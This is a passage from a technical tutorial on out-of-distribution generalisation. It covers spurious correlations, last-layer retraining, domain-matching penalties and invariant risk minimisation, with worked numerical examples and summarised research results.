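The same study compared a shared network, which computes one representation for both category and viewpoint, with a separate network for each task. The separate networks did much better on unseen combinations with all five network designs in the study, though the shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar ones. Networks that shared only their early layers had accuracy in between on unseen combinations, and this accuracy fell steadily as the tasks shared more layers.

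A pair of separate networks beat an enlarged shared network with eight times as many neurons, so size does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that features for identifying the car model should not vary with the angle, and features for identifying the angle should not vary with the model, but a shared representation has to keep both kinds of information. If that is right, a developer who trains one network to predict both a diagnosis and a patient's position in the scanner may make the diagnosis less reliable for new combinations of the two.

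### Scores for single neurons

Madan and colleagues looked for this division of labour in individual neurons of the last convolutional layer. For each neuron they filled in the grid of categories and viewpoints with its average activation in each cell, scaled so that the smallest value is 0 and the largest is 1. The neuron's preferred category is the row with the highest average. Let â be the average in that row and ā the average over all the other rows. For a neuron that responds mainly to category, the scores are:

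- selectivity S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)
- invariance I = 1 − (largest value in the preferred row − smallest value in that row)
- specialisation Γ = √(S × I)

Swapping rows and columns gives the scores for viewpoint. A neuron counts as a category neuron if it is more selective for category than for viewpoint, and otherwise as a viewpoint neuron.

Here are two category neurons with invented activations:

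| | Activation for the preferred car at five angles | Average | Average for other cars | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Neuron B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Both neurons have a selectivity of 0.6, but neuron B is of little use at the last two angles because its activation there, 0.2, is barely above its average for other cars. Selectivity alone does not reflect this because it averages over angles. The specialisation score multiplies selectivity by invariance, so a neuron with no invariance scores zero however selective it is.

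The typical specialisation score rose with the number of combinations in training and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Accuracy on unseen combinations showed the same trends. Most of the change in the score came from invariance; selectivity changed less. In the shared networks, about half of the neurons specialised in each task.

This evidence is a correlation, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge. Varied data could raise both the scores and the accuracy without one causing the other, and they did not switch off specialised neurons to see whether accuracy fell. A high invariance score also doesn't show that a neuron meets the definition of an attribute-invariant feature. The score compares averages over different pictures, so a neuron can score well even if its activation changes when a single car turns.

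### Objects in new orientations

A follow-up found that variety helps much more with some new viewpoints than with others. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. The training set always had 200,000 pictures, which showed between 10 and 40 of the objects in every orientation and the rest in only a narrow range. The researchers then tested whether the networks could recognise the narrow-range objects in orientations that the training pictures had shown only for the other objects.

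Accuracy rose with the number of fully seen objects, but mostly for orientations that amount to rotating a familiar picture on the page. It also rose for small turns away from a familiar view and for some views with a similar silhouette, such as an aeroplane from behind after training on the front. For other orientations, accuracy stayed at or below the 2% expected from guessing. A simple formula based on these three kinds of similarity predicted accuracy across orientations with a correlation above 0.8 in every setting. Pretraining on ImageNet did not meaningfully change the pattern.

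Cooper and colleagues also computed an invariance score, 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a is a neuron's average activation for an object in familiar orientations and b is its average in new ones. They left out weak activations, since a neuron that responds to nothing would otherwise look perfectly invariant. Higher scores were correlated with higher accuracy. The scores for fully and partly seen objects were also closely correlated, which suggests, but does not prove, that neurons learn to tolerate rotation on some objects and carry this over to others with similar parts.

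Training data that shows some objects from every orientation does not replace coverage of the others. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the networks failed on so many orientations because an unfamiliar view may show surfaces that were hidden before.

### Why ordinary training still uses spurious cues

In Coloured MNIST, colour helps a network fit the training data because it predicts the noisy label better than shape does. In practice, networks also use backgrounds even when the object alone determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tried to explain this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* by studying tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the invariant feature always determines the label, a linear classifier can separate the classes using that feature alone, and the spurious feature has only two values.

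The *max-margin classifier* is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct class. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step training procedure) approaches this solution when it runs for long enough.

Suppose shape is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A cow on grass requires w_shape + w_background ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w_shape − w_background ≥ 1. Any nonzero w_background makes one of these conditions harder to meet, so the smallest weights that meet both are w_shape = 1 and w_background = 0. This is true even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, so a correlation alone does not make the max-margin classifier use the background.

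The answer changes because some cows are harder to recognise than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate real images grow with the number of training examples, probably because larger collections contain more difficult cases. The many cows on grass include many difficult cases, while the few on sand include hardly any. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*.

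To see the effect, let the hardest cow on grass have a shape value of only 0.2, while the hardest cow on sand still has 1, and let the camels mirror them. (These numbers are invented.) A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. A classifier with weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background also gives both cows a score of 1:

- cow on grass: 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1
- cow on sand: 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1

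Its weight vector has length 1.8 instead of 5, so it is the max-margin solution. But on sand, the hard cow's score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let r be the length of the shortest shape-only weight vector that separates the minority examples, divided by the length of the shortest one that separates all examples. The max-margin classifier gives a background feature of ±1 a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on the weight rises towards 1. When the minority is as hard to separate as the full dataset, r is 1 and the weight is 0.

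The second mechanism, *statistical skew*, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. In the simple case where shape is always ±1, suppose a share p of the animals stand on their usual background. All examples have about the same loss at the start of training, so the first step changes each feature's weight in proportion to its average correlation with the label, which is 1 for shape and 2p − 1 for background. With p = 0.9, the background weight starts at 0.8 times the shape weight.

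Later steps reduce this share slowly. As the network fits the data, its loss shrinks and so do its updates, so the background's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million. A stronger correlation makes the decline even slower.

To isolate statistical skew in real networks, the researchers made two copies of every picture, one with the spurious cue matching the label and one with it reversed. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifier has the largest margin, so any effect had to come from how often each kind of copy appeared. On handwritten digits and small photographs, networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

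Giving rare examples more weight corrects the frequencies but leaves the geometry unchanged. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also notes that when a network has more than enough capacity to fit all the training data, weighting the examples does not necessarily change the predictor it learns.

An attribute can also reduce accuracy when it has no visible link to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, independently of the animal. When every test picture was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace the drop to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which would not show up in a table of tints and labels.

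### Both kinds of feature in one representation

The network may still learn about the animal. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

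| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the first. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores for a Waterbirds picture are roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so a strong enough background can outweigh the bird even when the network scores the bird correctly. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned many of their bird features there, but the researchers report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

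Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that ordinary training of a small two-layer network strengthens invariant and spurious features at once. In their model, each input contains one feature of each kind, and both agree with the label more often than not. If the spurious feature agrees with the label more often on average than the invariant one, it grows faster at every step, but the invariant feature keeps growing too.

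A harder test is whether ordinary features are good enough for a domain the network has never seen. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on all but one of the domains in standard collections such as PACS. They then froze the representation, fitted a new last layer with labelled pictures from every domain, including the one left out, and measured accuracy on separate pictures. They call this "cheating" because a real developer would not have labels from the left-out domain.

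The new last layer raised accuracy in the left-out domain by around 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a network trained from start to finish on all domains, though it was about five points lower on a few domains. A last layer fitted in the same way to a network that had only been pretrained was less accurate, so ordinary training on the other domains had helped, and the result did not come only from having thousands of features to choose from.

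The experiment shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the features are stable, because refitting the last layer on labelled pictures from the new domain adjusts its weights to what each feature means there. A developer without those pictures has to find suitable weights some other way.

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose DARE, which rescales the features of each training domain to a common mean and spread before fitting the last layer. On the same frozen features, DARE averaged 69.2% across the four domains of Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in different styles, compared with 66.0% for an ordinary last layer. It gained one point on PACS and none on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. DARE therefore missed most of the 10 to 15 points that could be gained by using test labels.

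### Refitting on balanced data

If the main problem is a known spurious correlation, a developer may not need data from the new domain. A small set of pictures in which the correlation is absent can be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take labelled pictures that the network has not trained on and sort them into groups by label and attribute. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
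3. Freeze the representation, discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the balanced pictures with logistic regression. A penalty on the weights pushes those of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

They tested it on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA, and on two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious cue is words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

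| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DFR | Average, ordinary training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious cue is useful. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss in the worst group, reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four datasets. Group DRO needs the attribute of every training example, while DFR needs attributes only for the small held-out set.

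Later work refitted the last layer on held-out data that was not balanced and still reported gains. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that training pictures of the same class end up with nearly identical representations, while held-out pictures stay more varied and so give the last layer more to learn from. But when they measured the representations, they found no such collapse within the usual training time.

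The better explanation was the balance of the held-out data. When the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, refitting was no better than ordinary training, but when the mix was more even, refitting was much better. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 gets 30 times the weight of one of the same class with p = 0.95. The pictures that break the spurious correlation gain the most weight because the first network fails mostly on them.

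Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found an improvement that needs no group labels. The usual penalty on large weights favours features whose values vary widely, because a small weight on them is enough to change the score. The penalty for using a feature with a variance of 25 is one twenty-fifth of the penalty for using a feature with a variance of 1, given the same effect on the score. If backgrounds vary more in the representation than birds do, the last layer will favour backgrounds.

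*Whitening* removes this advantage by making the features uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. The paper's theorem shows how much this can matter in an artificial example where the spurious feature has five times the scale of the useful one and matches the label 90% of the time. With little noise in either feature, the formulas give the useful feature a weight of 0.97, while the spurious one contributes only about 0.02 to the score. Whitening also improved accuracy on standard benchmarks and could improve DFR when added to it. The method assumes that spurious features are the ones with a large spread. It can also inflate meaningless features when there are about as many features as examples, which Holstege and colleagues counter by adjusting the estimated variances.

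### What refitting cannot recover

The last layer's only input is the representation, so if a network gives nearly the same numbers to a car and a truck, no choice of last-layer weights can reliably separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The label referred to the vehicle, but the digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. At 95% and 99%, a new last layer identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone, but at 100% it could not, because the network had learned the easy digit and too little about the vehicle. When the lower picture was simpler, such as a coat or a dress, refitting worked even at 100%.

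Refitting the last layer also has limits on ordinary photographs, though less extreme ones. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, and a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

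Chen and colleagues prove a related limit for the practical version of invariant risk minimisation. Switching to this method strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one if ordinary training has already learned the invariant feature well, but if that feature is still very weak, the next training step weakens it further. The proof doesn't cover refitting with balanced data, though that also depends on what the first stage has learned.

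Their experiment on Coloured MNIST comes closer to refitting because they froze the representation. Invariant risk minimisation reached 59.8% accuracy in the test domain with features from ordinary training. With features from the researchers' own method, FeAT, it reached 70.6%, close to the 72.0% they give as the best achievable. FeAT trains in rounds, each concentrating on the examples that the previous network got wrong while preserving what that network had learned from the rest.

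On real data, richer features made much less difference. Chen and colleagues applied DFR to both kinds of representation on datasets that include FMoW (satellite images) and Amazon (product reviews). Each row uses that dataset's standard measure, so the rows are not comparable.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR on ordinary features | DFR on FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
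| CivilComments | 55.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Amazon | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.3 |

FeAT added at most 1.6 points, and several of the differences are within the variation between runs. So either poor features were not the main obstacle in these datasets, or FeAT did not supply the missing ones. The large gain on Camelyon17 came from refitting on data that included pictures from the test domain, which also explains the gains of Rosenfeld and colleagues. On iWildCam and Amazon, refitting made the results worse. A new last layer discards what the old one learned from the full training set, and a smaller held-out set may not be enough to replace it.

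Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR is not sensitive to the choice of starting network and does not require stopping training early. But *Corner Cases* (2025), which tests networks on objects of unusual size and position, found that the benefit of DFR depended on how long the first network had trained, with the best result after 20 passes through the data. A developer who plans to refit should therefore save several versions of the network during training and compare them after refitting, because the version that performs best before refitting may not have the best features.

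## Training a network to ignore differences between domains

Refitting the last layer leaves the representation as ordinary training produced it. Other methods change how the whole network trains, so that it learns a different representation in the first place. They need to know which domain each training picture comes from, but not the values of any attribute, and they use no pictures from the new domain. Each of them minimises

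average loss over the training domains + λ × penalty.

The developer sets the penalty's weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Some penalties measure how much the distribution of the representation differs between domains. Others measure how far one shared last layer is from being the best one for each domain.

### Matching feature distributions

If the representation has the same distribution in every domain, it contains no information about which domain a picture came from. Methods that aim for this repeat four steps:

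1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures from each domain and compute their representations.
2. Compute the average classification loss.
3. Measure the distance between the representations of each pair of domains.
4. Add λ times the average distance to the loss, and adjust the whole network to reduce the total.

The methods differ in how they measure distance. The simplest is mean matching. If m_A and m_B are the average representations in domains A and B, the distance is ‖m_A − m_B‖², the sum of the squared differences over all features. Mean matching can miss obvious differences. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in A, and −3 and 3 equally often in B. Both averages are 0, so the feature adds nothing to the distance, even though any single value is enough to identify the domain.

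*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) includes mean matching as a special case, but its usual form compares individual examples with a similarity function k:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are representations from A, and b and b′ are from B. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2), which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the example, the average similarity is 0.57 within A, 0.50 within B and 0.07 between them, so MMD² is about 0.93. With this similarity function, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

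*CORAL*, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. With C_A and C_B for the two matrices and d for the number of features, the penalty is

‖C_A − C_B‖² / (4d²),

where the norm adds up the squared differences between entries. The feature in the example has a variance of 1 in A and 9 in B, so the penalty is 64/4 = 16. CORAL on its own ignores differences in the averages, and some implementations therefore add mean matching.

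*DANN*, a domain-adversarial neural network, has no fixed distance formula. It trains a second classifier h to name the domain from the representation, and trains the rest of the network to make that task harder. Let D be the average of −log(the probability that h gives to the true domain). The two parts then have opposing goals:

- the domain classifier h minimises D
- the representation g and the last layer f minimise the classification loss − λD.

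A *gradient reversal layer* between g and h does both in a single update. It passes the representation to h unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back from h to g. If two equally large domains have identical representations, the best h does no better than chance, and D is ln 2 (about 0.69).

A high D during training can also mean that h is weak. A safer check is to freeze the network after training and train a new domain classifier on its representations. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, turn the error rate e of such a classifier into a score, 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 if the classifier always recognises the domain and 0 if it guesses. The score stayed at its maximum under ordinary training on PACS and two other image collections. It fell when they added a matching penalty based on *optimal transport*, the least total movement that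 turns one set of representations into the other.

### When matching forces errors

Matching conflicts with accuracy when the classes are not equally common in every domain. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues described earlier, 50% of domain A and 90% of domain B are positive, and a perfectly matched network must call the same share q of pictures positive in both. It is therefore wrong on at least |q − 0.5| of the pictures in A and |q − 0.9| of those in B, and the two error rates add up to at least

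|q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4,

so the average error is at least 20%, however the network divides its errors between the domains.

In general, the average error is at least half the difference between the two shares. For the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% in the X-ray data, this minimum is 16.5%. Calling every image healthy would give an average error of 17.7%, so a perfectly matched network could do at most 1.2 percentage points better. In practice λ is finite, so the network can keep some mismatch if that lowers the loss.

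Researchers often justify matching with a bound on the error in a new domain:

error in new domain ≤ error in training domain + distance between representations + J.

J is the lowest total error that a single classifier could reach on the two domains with that representation. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people often treat J as a constant, although it depends on the representation. In the 50% and 90% example, matching can reduce both the training error and the distance to zero, but J is then at least 0.4, so the bound still allows an error of 40%.

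### Matching within each class

The usual remedy is to match the distributions separately for each class, positives in A with positives in B and negatives with negatives. For MMD and CORAL, the developer computes the distance once per class and adds up the results. For DANN, the developer can train one domain classifier per class or give h the label as an extra input. A perfect classifier then satisfies the constraint whatever the class shares are.

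Rare classes make these distances hard to estimate. At a pneumonia rate of 1.2%, a batch of 64 NIH images contains 0.77 pneumonia cases on average, and 46% of such batches contain none. The developer has to sample extra positives or collect them over several batches.

Class-wise matching can also reject a stable feature. In Coloured MNIST, a digit's label agrees with its shape 75% of the time. If digits from 5 to 9 make up 50% of domain A and 80% of domain B, shape still predicts the label equally well in both domains. But among pictures with label 1, the share of digits from 5 to 9 is 75% in A and 92% in B, so the penalty discourages the network from using shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for discrete inputs with noisy labels. When the mix of inputs differs between domains but the relation between input and label does not, class-wise matching rules out every informative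 representation for almost all pairs of mixes. Whether to match overall or within classes therefore depends on how the domains differ, and the earlier distinction between causal and confounded attributes is also relevant to this choice.

### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the distribution of the features differ between domains, as long as the same last layer is optimal in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate it with a small regression problem. The cause x₁ has variance σ², the outcome y is x₁ plus noise with variance σ², and the effect x₂ is y plus noise with variance 1. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear coefficients for predicting y in each domain.

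| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on x₁ is the same in both domains. A network trained in the ordinary way relies more on x₂, which tracks the outcome more closely. Minimising the loss in the worst domain would not help, because under standard conditions this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domain losses, as Arjovsky and colleagues show. Matching distributions across domains would exclude x₁ because its variance doubles between them.

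With R_k for the average loss in domain k, the IRM objective is

minimise the sum over k of R_k(f(g(x))), subject to f being a best last layer for g in every domain k.

This is hard to solve directly, because checking the condition requires finding the best last layer in every domain each time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty, whose unusual form follows from their derivation.

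If the penalty is the distance between the shared last layer and the best last layer for each domain, gradient descent cannot follow it to the right answer, because the penalty can grow along the way. Suppose the representation is (x₁, c·x₂) and the shared last layer uses only x₁. When c is tiny, the best last layer for each domain puts a huge weight on the second feature to compensate, which makes the penalty huge too. The penalty drops suddenly to zero only when c reaches 0, which is the right answer.

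Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure the slope of each domain's loss with respect to the last layer's weights. For a convex loss, the slope is zero exactly when the weights are optimal, and it changes smoothly as c approaches zero. A loophole remains, because the network can shrink the slope by multiplying the representation by a small number and the weights by a large one, without changing any prediction. They close it by fixing the last layer as multiplication by w = 1, so that the trainable network outputs the class score s(x) itself. The practical objective is

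sum over k of [ R_k(s) + λ × (slope of R_k(w·s) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

For labels 0 and 1 and logistic loss, the slope in a domain is the average of (p(x) − y) × s(x), where p(x) is the predicted probability of label 1. The slope is zero if multiplying all the scores by a common factor would not lower the loss in that domain. The penalty therefore detects scores that are too confident in one domain and too cautious in another.

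A training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch from each domain and compute the scores.
2. Multiply them by w = 1 and compute the losses in two separate halves of each batch.
3. For each domain, compute the slope with respect to w in each half and multiply the two slopes together.
4. Add up the losses and λ times these products, and update the network while keeping w at 1.

The two halves are needed because squaring a single noisy slope would add its sampling noise to the penalty. Wang and colleagues found that the IRM penalty did not lower the domain-recognition score, though matching did in the same comparison. A network can satisfy IRM and still encode which domain a picture came from.

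### V-REx and the size of the penalty

V-REx, a variant of a method called risk extrapolation, uses a simpler penalty, the variance of the domain losses:

average of R_1, …, R_K + λ × variance of R_1, …, R_K.

It needs no dummy weight w, and each training step requires only the loss in each domain. The idea is that a network that depends on a correlation that changes between domains will do better in some domains than in others.

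Requiring equal losses across domains is different from requiring that the same classifier be best in each. In the regression problem, predicting y from x₁ is correct in both domains, but the average squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other because the second is noisier. V-REx penalizes the variance of these losses, which is 25, while the IRM penalty is zero. V-REx can therefore push a network away from a good rule just because one hospital has more ambiguous cases.

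One can calculate both penalties by hand on Coloured MNIST. A colour-only predictor fitted to the pooled data assigns 85% probability to the label that colour indicates, so its score is ±ln(0.85/0.15) = ±1.73. Its slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − r) in a domain where colour agrees with the label at rate r. The two training domains have rates of 90% and 80%, which give slopes of −0.087 and +0.087, each with a square of 0.0075. A shape-only predictor has a slope of zero in both domains because shape is equally reliable in each.

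| Predictor | Average training loss | IRM penalty (mean over domains) | V-REx penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 75% |

Shape has the lower total only if λ × 0.0075 exceeds the difference in loss, 0.140, so λ must be above about 18.6. For shape to have a lower total than the predictor that combines shape and colour, λ must exceed about 62 for IRM and about 44 for V-REx. Even then, the optimum keeps some weight on colour, which shrinks as λ increases but never reaches zero, because a small weight on colour lowers the loss in proportion to that weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

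Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM networks reached 70.8% accuracy in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, where ordinary training reached 17.1%. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the settings for IRM in that experiment were chosen using accuracy in the test domain. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen settings and a squared loss. IRM still clearly beat ordinary training, but the network with the best value of the training objective, which a developer without test labels could easily have picked, had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

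### A zero penalty without a stable feature

The practical penalty constrains one number per domain, which is much weaker than requiring each value of the representation to have the same expected label in every domain. Kamath and colleagues show the difference in a simplified Coloured MNIST with one bit for shape and one for colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% at test. The labels are −1 and 1, and each prediction in the table estimates the average label, in the direction that shape indicates.

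| Predictor | When colour agrees with shape | When colour conflicts | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on colour more than ordinary training does. In the first training domain, the correct values are 0.95 when the cues agree and 0.38 when they conflict. The IRM predictor is slightly too confident on the many pictures where they agree and much too cautious on the few where they conflict. These errors cancel in the slope, so it is zero, and the same happens in the second domain.

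Adding more domains of this kind cannot reveal the problem, because the slope is a linear function of how often colour agrees with the label. If it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at every rate. The shape-only predictor also has a slope of zero, so only the average training loss separates the two predictors. The shape-only predictor has the lower loss only if colour agrees with the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average.

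All three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time at test, and the harm is only in how confident the predictions are. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these rates, IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRM's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

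Sampling noise causes the opposite problem, making IRM discard shape along with colour if λ is too large for the amount of data. Kamath and colleagues found that when agreement rates differed slightly from their true values, as they would in any finite dataset, the only predictor with a slope of exactly zero in three domains was the one that always outputs zero.

### Stable features that carry little information elsewhere

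Even the exact version of IRM can choose badly among stable features. Kamath and colleagues construct two such features, x₁ and x₂, each with values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the average label for cases with a given value of x₁ is 0.3 times that value, and the same holds for x₂. Because of how the two features interact, IRM can use only one of them. x₁ is 0 in a third of cases in every domain, while the share of zeros in x₂ varies between domains.

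When x₂ is 0, it gives no information about the label. If x₂ is seldom 0 in the training domains, it gives a lower training loss than x₁, and IRM selects it. In a new domain where x₂ is almost always 0, the loss with x₂ rises to nearly 0.50, the same as always predicting 0, while the loss with x₁ stays at 0.47. The prediction is still correct given the value of x₂, but x₂ now provides much less information about the label. The same would happen with an X-ray sign that indicates disease equally reliably in every hospital if the scanners in a new hospital rarely showed it.

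Kamath and colleagues study when a feature that is stable in the training domains stays stable elsewhere. They prove that, for inputs with finitely many values, almost any two training domains are enough to guarantee this for exact IRM if the data distribution is an *analytic* function of some underlying parameters. The behaviour of an analytic function, such as a polynomial, in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. If the distribution is only continuous in those parameters, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the distribution can start to change in a new way just outside the range they cover. For the practical version of IRM, the proof needs a continuous range of training domains.

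### Too few domains

Coloured MNIST has a single spurious feature, and two domains are enough to reveal it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies the case of many spurious features. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d others are domain-specific, and their averages for each label change between domains. All features follow normal distributions, class proportions are constant and training data are unlimited.

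If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, training on more than d domains ensures, barring coincidences, that any informative representation satisfying the exact IRM condition ignores the domain-specific features. With d or fewer training domains, some representation that uses domain-specific features also satisfies the condition, and it has a lower training loss than the predictor IRM is supposed to find.

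An example with two features, two countries and invented numbers shows why. The features are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, both with a variance of 1, and the averages for camels are the negatives of those for cows.

| Average for cows | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither greenness nor brightness has the same relation to the label in A and B, but their sum does. A network trained on A and B can therefore use the sum without violating the IRM condition, but it will fail in a country where both averages are negative for cows. Adding country C to the training data would show that the sum's relation to the label also changes between countries. Each extra domain removes one such combination, so a network with hundreds of domain-specific features would need hundreds of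 domains, while PACS has four.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that the misleading solution can use domain-specific features alone. If the remaining combination is predictive enough and the classes are not too unequal, such a predictor satisfies the condition and has a lower error rate in the training domains than the best predictor based on the fixed features.

For nonlinear networks, one can construct a predictor that ignores domain-specific features on inputs close to the training domains and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. With 1,000 domain-specific features, "close" can mean within about 1.2 times the typical distance from a domain's centre. The constructed predictor then differs from the ideal one on fewer than one training picture in a trillion, so its penalty is close to zero and no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In a domain far enough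 from all the training domains, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, almost all of those answers are wrong.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective does not rule it out, but not that gradient descent would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar penalties, so replacing the IRM penalty with one of these does not avoid the problem.

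### Domains that do not overlap

The exact IRM condition compares the expected label only at values of the representation that occur in more than one domain, so it places no constraint on a representation whose values each occur in only one. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Coloured MNIST in which a network can exploit this. Label 1 makes up 90% of the first training domain and 10% of the second. Pictures with label 1 are mostly green in the first domain and mostly blue in the second, while pictures with label 0 are mostly red in both. Colour therefore helps to identify the domain as well as the label.

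A network that identifies the domain perfectly and ignores the digit can give label 1 a probability of 90% in the first domain and 10% in the second. It is right 90% of the time in both, so its IRM penalty is zero and increasing λ does not raise its training objective. Its loss is 0.325, below the 0.562 of a shape-only predictor on the original Coloured MNIST. In a test domain with equal class shares, it is right half the time.

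Guo and colleagues found that IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply once more than 75% of pictures had the colour typical of their label and domain. In the original dataset, the two training domains have such similar colours that a network can hardly tell them apart. Real domains are often easier to recognise, as the hospitals were in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues.

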